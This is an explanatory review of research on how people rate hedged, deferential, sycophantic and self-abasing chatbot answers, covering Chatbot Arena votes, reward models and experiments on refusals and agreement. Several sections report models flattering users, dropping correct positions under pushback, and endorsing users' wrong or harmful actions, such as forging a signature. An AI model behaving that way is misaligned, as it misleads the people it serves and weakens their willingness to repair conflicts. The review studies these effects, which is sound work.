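# Do People Rate Hesitant, Deferential or Fragile-Seeming AI Answers Higher Than Firm Ones?

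## What counts as a fragile or deferential answer, and how preferences are measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), and the companies that build these models rely heavily on people's judgments of the output. A person either picks the better of two answers to the same prompt or rates a single answer. Developers use these judgments to train later models, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) note in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that providers also watch user ratings for signs that a release has got worse, and that buyers use the leaderboards to choose a model.

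People who rate an answer respond to its manner as well as its content. If they prefer hesitant, deferential or fragile-seeming answers to firm ones, a model that gives such answers can rank higher on a leaderboard even when its advice is no better, and training on the same ratings can push later models toward the same manner. It is hard to tell whether raters have this preference because "fragile" and "deferential" cover at least four different properties, and an answer can have any one of them without the others.

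### Four properties

*Hedging* is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "I think", "it may be" or an outright "I don't know". *Deference* means letting the user's stated view or wish change the substance of an answer. *Low-status tone* is wording typical of a speaker who asks or pleads rather than commands or proclaims. *Displayed vulnerability* means a system's statements of its own mistakes, weakness, fear or distress, whether or not the system feels anything.

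A *firm* answer states its conclusion plainly and keeps it under pressure unless the user gives a reason to change. Dropping a wrong answer after a user points out the error does not count as deference. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed an experimental chatbot to hold its position under challenge unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider.

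Researchers often discuss such answers as *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement, flattery or validation. Deference is sycophancy in the substance of an answer. The term covers a wide range of behaviour. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that two well-known tests give opposite results for Google's Gemini models. Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures how readily a model yields to a factual rebuttal, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness, among other things, in personal advice. Both tests may be sound, since they measure different behaviour.

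Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct position after the user pushed back got the highest average rating. Language that merely conveys deference to the user averaged 0.21, close to neutral. That item concerned tone, not substance, so it is closer to low-status tone than to deference as defined above. Individual experts disagreed considerably, but on average they distinguished fairly clearly between giving way and sounding humble.

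Tone is harder to measure than a reversed answer. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) offers a usable but rough measure of status, based on what sort of speaker a text fits. It uses GPT-2, a small, older language model, to compute how probable the text is after "He commanded", "He proclaimed" and "He demanded", and how probable it is after "He pleaded", "He mentioned" and "He asked". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so a negative score means that the text reads more like something a person would plead or ask. Four human annotators who judged status reached at least moderate agreement on chatbot outputs but only fair agreement on ordinary web text.

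AI models have displayed vulnerability in practice. In August 2025, Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* described a Gemini reply that repeatedly said "I am a disgrace", which Google's Logan Kilpatrick attributed to a looping bug. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measured the tendency systematically. Raters scored over 70% of eight-turn test conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, as containing high negative emotion. The share was under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

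### One question, five answers

Suppose a user writes a short Python program that should process every item in a list. The loop runs over `range(len(items) - 1)`, so it skips the last item. The user asks, "My code is right, isn't it?" Five possible replies follow.

| Answer | Wording | The correction |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | "No. The loop skips the last item. Use `range(len(items))`." | Kept |
| Hedged | "I think the loop may skip the last item. It might be better to use `range(len(items))`." | Kept, with less stated confidence |
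| Gives way | "Yes, your code is right." | Lost |
| Receptive | "I can see why it looks right, since it runs without an error. But the loop skips the last item. Use `range(len(items))`." | Kept |
| Self-abasing | "I'm sorry, I'm a hopeless assistant and you deserve better. The loop skips the last item. Use `range(len(items))`." | Kept |

Only the answer that gives way leaves the user with a broken program and no warning. The receptive and self-abasing replies contain the same fix as the firm one and differ from it only in manner. A reply can also be low-status without being self-abasing, as in "Could I just mention that the loop skips the last item?"

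The hedged reply is less clear-cut. It recommends the same fix but also indicates how sure the user should be, which can itself be wrong. The usual standard is *calibration*, the match between expressed or perceived confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a system attaches "90% sure" to a hundred answers and ninety are correct, its confidence is well calibrated. Anyone can confirm the skipped item by running the program, so "I think" and "may" express too little confidence here. On a question with thin evidence, the same words would be accurate and the firm wording would be misleading.

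*Receptiveness* means wording that shows the speaker has considered the other person's view, whether or not they agree with it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from deference using the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be poor. The model can acknowledge why someone might like the poem and still call it flawed. It can also drop its own judgment without any acknowledgment, by replying that it likes the poem, so the warmth of a reply doesn't show whether the model deferred.

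These properties overlap, which makes them hard to study separately. Isley and colleagues note that hedging is among the features that make a speaker sound receptive. Hedging can also express deference, as in the reply "It probably does what you need," which is both hedged and deferential. Experimenters can separate manner from substance by varying one and holding the other fixed. Isley and colleagues rewrote replies to be more receptive but kept the verdict the same, while *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) kept the instructions on tone, formatting and style identical and varied only how the AI responded to people's views. A preference found in the first design can't be a preference for being agreed with, because neither version agrees.

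### How studies record a preference

The simplest instrument is a rating scale. A participant rates each code answer, say from 1 to 7, for quality, trustworthiness or satisfaction. Scales are easy to run and show how large a difference is, but participants have to remember the standard they are using, and it can shift.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that raters' standards change over time. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models side by side, and picks one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Within a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat.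 In their explanation, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of what the voter will accept. If that threshold rises, or voters notice more flaws, they reject more pairs without changing which answer they prefer. A 5 out of 7 for a hedged answer in 2023 may therefore not mean the same as a 5 today.

A *preference judgment*, a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt, avoids much of this problem. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues say they chose this method for the website because they could not expect a large crowd of strangers to share one grading rubric. The site became a major source of such judgments, with over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). But a vote records only which answer won, so when a visitor picks the receptive code answer over the firm one, researchers can't tell from the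 vote whether the opening clause made the difference.

Ratings and direct choices can even contradict each other. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite an old finding from psychology that people will choose A over B directly and then rate B higher on a scale. A study that collects ratings and a study that collects choices may therefore disagree about hedging even if both were done correctly.

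Some questionnaires ask how an answer came across rather than whether the participant liked it, and the two need to be measured separately. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) distinguishes several facets of perceived sycophancy and finds that one of them, excitement, is associated with favourable impressions of the AI, while obsequiousness is not.

Other researchers ask people whether they would use the system again, or a similar question. Isley and colleagues, for example, asked participants which of two commenters they would rather approach with a personal problem of their own. These answers are still stated intentions. *Reliance* means acting on an AI's answer, and researchers have to observe it. In the code example, they would check whether the user changes the loop. A user could find the firm reply rude, rate it 3 out of 7, and still fix the bug.

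Naveed and Fain measured both ratings and outcomes. In one study, 200 people reported their opinions before and after discussing policy questions with a chatbot, and rated its respectfulness, their trust in it and their satisfaction. In another, 198 people revised their own emails after getting feedback. The personality the chatbot was instructed to adopt affected the ratings, and the firm version scored lower on respect and satisfaction. Personality made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or to the quality of the finished emails, so approval ratings don't substitute for measuring those outcomes.

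### Who is doing the rating

The rater may be the user in the conversation, a paid annotator, or an onlooker reading someone else's exchange. I expect the rater's role to matter most for deference.

The user who asked about the loop hoped to hear "yes", and the firm reply contradicts that user but not the annotator or the onlooker. But the user has a program to fix and may come to value the correction, while an annotator who never runs the code may not notice that "Yes, your code is right" is false.

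Naveed and Fain studied users in their own conversations, and Chatbot Arena's voters mostly judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Isley and colleagues instead asked 200 onlookers to read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, compare two replies to each post, and guess which reply the asker would be more likely to listen to. These guesses are evidence of how a reply comes across to a bystander, but they don't establish whether the asker would listen.

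Paid annotators supply much of the data for training, but they may interpret their task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, they also found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair scored by one person, and in about 20% of the pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably steadier where one answer is clearly better. By that reasoning, annotators who spot the bug should reliably mark down the reply that gives way, but their choice between the firm and receptive replies, which share the same fix, could easily depend on their mood or the wording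 of the instructions.

### From choices to scores

A pile of individual choices is not yet a ranking. The standard way to turn one into the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Chiang and colleagues adopted for Chatbot Arena in place of chess-style Elo ratings. It gives every competitor a score, r, and ties the scores to the chance of winning:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

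The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores mean even odds. If A's score is higher by 1, A should win about 73 of every 100 comparisons. Statisticians start from the votes and look for the scores that make those votes most probable.

Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct or even acceptable. The formula also doesn't account for why raters preferred an answer. If 73 of 100 raters picked the receptive code answer over the firm one, the receptive answer would lead by about one point, the same lead it would have if those 73 had picked it for fixing a bug that the firm answer missed.

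Leaderboards score whole models, but developers can also score single answers with a *reward model*, which they train on preference judgments to give higher scores to the answers people chose. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model lets developers score far more answers than annotators could read, including answers no person has compared.

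An *LLM judge* is a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person, usually on written instructions. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the method as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to collect. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had people and LLMs fill in the same six-item questionnaire about replies written at five levels of validation. The LLM ratings reproduced the five-level pattern, but their values on the scale did not match the human ratings.

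## How people rate hedged answers and admissions of ignorance

People say they want an AI to admit when it doesn't know something. But when researchers showed them such an admission beside a confident answer, most people picked the confident answer, even in an experiment where the researchers had told them it was false. The claim that raters give lower ratings to honest uncertainty comes largely from four studies from 2023 and 2024, which used models that developers have since replaced.

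The four studies don't all test the same kind of answer. In the code example, "I think the loop may skip the last item" is hedged but still tells the user what to fix, unlike "I don't know whether your loop is right." The evidence that people dislike answers that only admit ignorance is much stronger than the evidence that they dislike hedged ones.

### Admissions of ignorance against known falsehoods

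In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, five pairs of ChatGPT replies about events too recent for the model to know, and asked which reply in each pair they preferred. One reply acknowledged that ChatGPT might not know the answer, and the other gave a confident, false one. The instructions explained this in advance, so anyone who read both replies could tell which was false.

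Seventy-one people made 355 choices and picked the falsehood in 247 of them (69.6%). In a second experiment, 80 people made the same kind of choice, then judged whether a particular sentence in their chosen reply was true or false. If they judged wrongly, they had to wait 30 seconds. They still picked the falsehood in 273 of 400 choices (68%). After picking it, they judged the sentence correctly 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so confusion about what they had picked probably doesn't explain much of the result.

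Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues wrongly treated every choice as independent, though each person made five, so someone who always picks the longer reply would count five times. The harshest correction is to assume that everyone made the same choice all five times. This shrinks the sample from 355 choices to 71 people and divides the test statistic by five, from 54.4 to about 10.9. A result that large would still turn up by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. The second experiment's result also remains statistically significant after this correction.

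More worryingly, the paper contradicts itself about the first experiment. Its breakdown by gender lists 247 choices for the admission and 108 for the falsehood, exactly the reverse of the main result. If the table is right, the main finding for that experiment is backwards. It's more likely that someone swapped the labels, since the abstract and the rest of the text consistently report more choices for the falsehood. The second experiment is safer to cite because its table and text agree on which answer was more popular, though its totals differ slightly, with 400 choices in the text, 405 in the gender table and 404 in the education table.

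The paper also reports a strong link between education and choice in the second experiment. Participants with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, while the graduate-school group chose the admission of ignorance 84% of the time and the high-school group 90%. I would ignore this finding because each participant made five choices, which means the graduate-school group had only about nine people and the high-school group had two.

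Even if the main result is sound, it covers a narrow case. The admission of ignorance gave no information about the question, and no participant saw a tentative or partial answer. Participants hadn't asked the questions and had no use for the answers, so they may have preferred the false answer because it looked more complete. People will apparently choose a false answer over an empty one when nothing depends on it, but this doesn't show how they would choose between a firm answer and a hedged one.

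### What people say they want

The same participants answered very differently when Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues asked for their views. In the second experiment, they rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, and of it providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. In the first experiment, the ratings were 4.11 and 3.17. Participants also commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare the participants to people who say they prefer healthy food and then choose junk food.

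The comparison is a little unfair to participants who wanted accurate information, because one reply was false and the other gave no information. A person can consistently think that a chatbot should be accurate and still find a particular admission of ignorance useless. But the rating of 1.25 is hard to reconcile with choosing incorrect information two times out of three, so some of the gap between stated and actual preferences seems real.

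Interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggest that people who ask for honesty may want an answer with an indication of confidence, rather than a bare admission of ignorance. All the participants agreed that it was important to know how confident a chatbot was in its response. Most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high" or "low", and some would use it to decide which answers to check. They disagreed about what confidence meant, and one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer.

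In another pair of experiments in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, participants chose between an ordinary ChatGPT reply and the same reply with its true statements in bold and underlined and its false ones crossed out in grey. About 60% of choices went to the ordinary version in one experiment, and 51% in the other, which added the step of judging a sentence. Participants said that the markings helped with fact-checking but that the plain text looked neater. Even the 60% result is no longer statistically significant if we apply the same harsh correction for repeated choices. So people were far less opposed to seeing which parts of an answer were unreliable than to getting no answer, although this compares separate experiments with different materials.

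### Cautious wording in ratings and votes

The other early studies looked at uncertainty in ordinary model output. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions about tone, such as to be authoritative and persuasive or to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each reply from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked specific errors. The researchers checked 300 of the replies themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

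| Instruction on tone | Replies in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Replies in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the most factual errors in the cautious replies, which had the fewest by the researchers' count. The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many presumably relied on how the reply sounded. The researchers' count is imperfect too. They knew what they were testing, and they point out that the cautious replies tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

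The crowdworkers also gave the cautious replies the lowest scores for quality, but it's hard to tell how much of this was due to tone. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis, but the instruction also changed the content of other replies. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater could mark this down for the missing recipe, regardless of the hedge.

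Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the replies, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the questionnaire asked how "assertive and persuasive" each reply was, and good answers are often persuasive because they are good. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether assertiveness raises quality ratings or quality raises assertiveness ratings. The study is therefore better evidence that firm wording hides errors than that people prefer firm wording for its own sake.

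Hosking and colleagues also suggest that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At a given level of rated quality, Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models, including Cohere's Command. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched public datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. They counted expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of the texts they chose, a small but statistically significant difference.

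Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts than in the chosen ones, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs directly, raters chose text that simply stated the answer somewhat more often than text that hedged or expressed certainty, and they chose hedged text less often than text that expressed certainty. So raters had a mild bias against hedging, but they didn't favor expressions of certainty either.

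Even this mild bias might reflect correctness rather than wording. Models may hedge more when they are more likely to be wrong, in which case raters who cared only about correctness would still reject more hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models with multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with an expression of certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those with a hedge. The rejected texts in the datasets could likewise have been less accurate.

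Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested an open-source reward model trained on the datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's", so that only the wording varied. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings expressing certainty 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain opening would beat a hedged one more than 99 times in 100. The human choices were not nearly so lopsided. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak pattern in its training data, or the short fragments may have been too unlike that data for the scores to mean much.

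Real users' votes are the subject of Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They took 5,240 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rate each reply on properties such as politeness, clarity and whether it admitted limits. They measured length by counting words. For each of the 29 properties, a pair got a value φ of +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did and 0 if they were level. They then looked for the weights, α, that best predicted the votes:

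P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)))

This formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, but it splits the gap between two replies into a separate contribution from each property. If the replies differ only in that A scores higher on one property, A's chance of winning depends only on that property's weight. A chance below 50% means voters dislike the property.

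Admitting limits was among the three properties voters liked least in all nine groups of requests that Li and colleagues highlight, which range from advice and creative writing to questions that contain a mistake. For GPT-4-Turbo, it was in the bottom three in only two of those groups. Voters also cared surprisingly little about errors. A reply with fewer severe errors than its rival, but otherwise equal, had a 63% chance of winning. With fewer moderate errors, the chance was 52%.

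But "admitting limits" can cover several kinds of reply. Users' dislike of it was especially clear for unsafe requests, where the admission may well be a refusal to help, and for chitchat and value judgments. Li and colleagues conclude that users want all their requests addressed, even unsafe ones. We can't infer much about how people would rate "I'm about 70% sure" from their votes against "I can't help with that".

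One of their results suggests that voters can accept some uncertainty. Helping to clarify what the user meant when a request was unclear was one of the three properties voters liked most. A reply that does this helps the user even if it doesn't settle the question.

### Results with newer models

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the best recent test in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, on topics such as health, law and finance, with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, some correct and others deliberately false. Participants also saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group, each worded as "I'm unable to answer that question" or a close variant. Unlike the participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, they weren't told which answers were false, and they rated answers one at a time instead of choosing between two. The analysis accounted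 for each person giving many ratings.

People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. On a five-point scale, false answers scored about 0.75 points below correct ones, while refusals scored 1.94 points below answers in general. False answers therefore scored roughly 1.5 points higher than refusals, even though participants rated the false answers 0.82 points lower than correct ones for accuracy.

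This supports the main finding of Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues with newer models, many more people and a different way of recording preferences. If even a wrong guess earns a better rating than a refusal, training a model on those ratings rewards it for guessing rather than declining to answer, however low its confidence. Nahar and colleagues warn about this problem.

Giving a reason for the refusal helped a little. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, satisfaction with them rose from 1.23 to 1.91 if the AI added that it had found too little relevant information, or conflicting information. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Even 1.91 is a poor rating, and the average across all 18 replies was still slightly lower than in the group that saw no refusals.

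When participants rated the AI as a whole at the end, on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, their ratings did not differ significantly between systems that refused some questions and the one that never did. Studies that compare single answers may therefore overstate how much an occasional admission of ignorance harms a product. However, participants did not rate the refusing systems' other answers as more accurate than those of the system that answered everything.

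*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) provides the closest thing to evidence against a preference for firm answers. Participants evaluated claims with help from an AI that used different rhetorical patterns. They did not prefer a pattern called "Oracle" to more contemplative ones, and they liked one called "Alternative Framing" best. This counts against the idea that people always prefer the most authoritative style. But it isn't evidence that they prefer hedges, because the patterns are whole ways of presenting a response and may differ in much more than how certain the wording is.

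Research on human advisers also gives some reason to doubt that people generally dislike uncertainty. Nahar and colleagues cite work in which people did not necessarily respond badly to advisers who expressed uncertainty, and other work in which advisers could seem more expert when their confidence varied between predictions. But they also cite a study of LLMs in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in the model and their reliance on it.

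Neither of the 2026 experiments compared the same answer with and without a hedge. The finding that people dislike refusals also holds for newer models, but the narrower claim about phrases such as "I think" still depends on the older preference data, where the effect was small and the answers may have differed in other ways.

### Why people might mark uncertainty down

People may rate hedged answers lower because they read a hedge as a sign of incompetence. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study seem to have done this, since they marked more factual errors in cautious replies than in firm ones, even though the cautious replies contained fewer. If this is the main cause, a hedge should lower an answer's rating even when the answer is correct and complete.

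The refusal experiment fits this less well. Participants saw refusals as less confident than answers, but refusals didn't make them think the system was less competent overall. Adding a reason made occasional refusals more satisfying but didn't reliably make the AI seem more confident in them, so something besides apparent confidence must have raised the satisfaction ratings.

A simpler explanation is that uncertain replies often contain less information. This fits refusals and bare admissions of ignorance well. In an earlier part of their study, Hosking and colleagues tested which of ten types of error best predicted low quality scores across 900 texts. Refusing a reasonable request was the strongest predictor, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Li and colleagues found that voters often favoured long or informative replies. If this explanation is right, "I think the loop may skip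 the last item" should be rated almost as highly as the firm version, because the user gets the same fix.

Hedged answers also leave readers with more work. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. People chose to rely on it about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or expressed certainty, and to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. Looking it up can be a sensible response to a hedge, though whether it leads to better decisions is a separate question.

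People may value a warning more when it saves them work. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, participants who had to judge a sentence chose the marked-up replies more often than those who did not, and the markings made that judgment easier. The difference could be chance, because it comes from two groups of about 75 people and is not reliable after correction for repeated choices. The bare admission of ignorance offered no comparable help with the original question, and the two groups chose it at nearly the same rate.

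Nahar and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure people's "need for cognitive closure", meaning a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People who scored high gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. But both high and low scorers were more satisfied with answers than with refusals, by almost the same margin (1.93 and 1.96 points, respectively).

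## How people rate an AI that agrees with them or leaves the decision to them

People sometimes reward an AI for giving way to them, even though this often removes the right advice from its answer, which hedging need not do. In the largest experiments on this question, participants rated an AI higher when it took their side in a personal conflict than when it told them they were in the wrong. Smaller experiments suggest limits to this preference. Agreement seemed less authentic when it came with compliments, and people lost trust in an AI that endorsed their guesses on factual questions.

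An AI can also defer by laying out the options and leaving the choice to the user. This doesn't require agreeing with the user, so people who like one kind of deference may not like the other.

### Taking the user's side in a conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user's statement but still validates the user.

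They first measured how common this is, using 11,587 prompts and 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and members of Meta's Llama 3 family. An LLM judge picked out the replies that explicitly took a side, and the researchers calculated the share of those that endorsed the user's action. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster in 51% of cases. On statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

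The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human endorsement rate for those Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase over zero is undefined. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side. For the median model, the rate on advice questions was based on only 885 of 3,027 replies.

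Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, adapted from the Reddit forum, in which the community had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or faulted their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns with an AI that either affirmed their actions or did not. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement in points on seven-point scales.

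| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
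| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In every experiment, participants rated the adviser higher on every measure when it endorsed them. The endorsement also made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the endorsement.

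The effects were smallest in the live chats, even though those participants had the most at stake. This may be because people know more about their own conflicts than about a story they have just read, so they are harder for an AI to sway. But the live chats differed from the other experiments in several ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A lack of information can't easily explain these ratings, though it could explain the ratings of refusals. Participants rated the endorsing replies higher in quality even though those replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, which was relevant.

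Friendliness doesn't explain much either. In the first experiment, some participants read warm, informal replies and others read machine-like ones, and endorsement affected most ratings similarly in both groups. The exception was trust in the adviser's integrity, which endorsement raised by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm. That difference only just reached statistical significance.

The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, and they report that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit endorsement. The gap in ratings could therefore come from people rating agreement higher, rating criticism lower, or both. If they mostly rate criticism lower, a model could get better ratings just by withholding it. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so "preferred" here means that one group gave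 higher ratings than another.

### How much agreement is too much

To call a model excessively agreeable, researchers need a standard for how much agreement is appropriate. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the study's human standard in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, which had published the study. Meng accepts that affirming replies caused the changes in people's intentions. But in passages Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not capture real social life, where people flatter each other too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic AI might also seem less empathetic and be less appealing to use.

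In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They chose the judgments of strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as neutral and objective. A second baseline, from online crowdworkers, supported the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues say that whether people closer to the user would have differed more or less from the models is still an open question.

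Meng's objection to the baseline weakens the 49% figure but not the experiments, which compared one AI reply with another. Even if a user's friends endorsed the user as often as the models do, participants would still have rated the endorsing AI higher. Meng's concern about empathy is harder to dismiss. Cheng and colleagues answer that they separated endorsement from a warm style, but their results suggest that people still rate a disapproving AI lower when its style is warm, and more tactful wording might change that.

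The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues also disagreed about which behaviours are sycophantic, although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect consistency between experts.

The experts gave similar scores to open agreement with a user's position (1.13) and to subtler support for it, such as selective evidence (1.20). Behaviour directed at the user as a person scored 1.15 when explicit, as with unwarranted praise, but only 0.14 when implicit, as with softened feedback.

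*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a stricter test with three conditions. The user must give a cue that invites agreement, the reply must move toward that cue, and the move must compromise independent judgment or appropriate correction. The reply needn't contain a factual error, but warmth and genuine agreement don't count as sycophancy.

This test makes the live chats harder to interpret. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody had made a comparable judgment about the participants' own conflicts, and some of them may have been right. The affirming AI could therefore have deserved part of its higher rating, because it was correct to agree with those participants.

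### Agreement with and without compliments

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, compared a chatbot that agrees with users to one that presents both sides, rather than to one that disapproves. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. Every version opened with the benefits and drawbacks, then asked for the participant's opinion. Two versions then took the participant's side, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. The other two kept presenting both sides. One version in each pair used praise such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other had a neutral, professional tone.

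Participants who talked to a chatbot that took their side felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws than those who got the balanced discussion, scoring 2.09 against 2.75 on a measure of both. So people can react badly to a chatbot that doesn't side with them, even when it isn't criticising them.

But agreement did not make the chatbot seem more authentic overall. Its effect depended on tone, as these average ratings out of 7 show.

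| Tone | Moves to the user's view | Stays balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot gave compliments, participants found it more authentic if it stayed balanced than if it agreed with them, but the reverse was true when it gave none. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal at face value but become suspicious when several arrive together. Twenty-six participants who used the complimentary, agreeing version expressed scepticism in their comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". When the chatbot agreed without giving compliments, some participants took its agreement as praise for their reasoning. One thought the chatbot, which had been instructed to agree, did so because he was "making good points" and not because of its programming.

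The effect of agreement differed significantly between the two tones (p = 0.033), but a rough calculation from the reported standard errors suggests that neither gap in the table would be significant by itself. Sun and Wang nevertheless describe the gap for the complimentary chatbot as significant. Participants rated the complimentary versions as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81 out of 7), so the experiment may have been a weak test of flattery.

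The evidence on trust is even more indirect. Sun and Wang estimate how much agreement changed perceived authenticity and how strongly perceived authenticity predicted trust, but they don't report a comparison of average trust across the four versions. By this estimate, quiet agreement raises trust and flattering agreement lowers it. But participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, and people who already trusted the chatbot may have been more willing to call it authentic.

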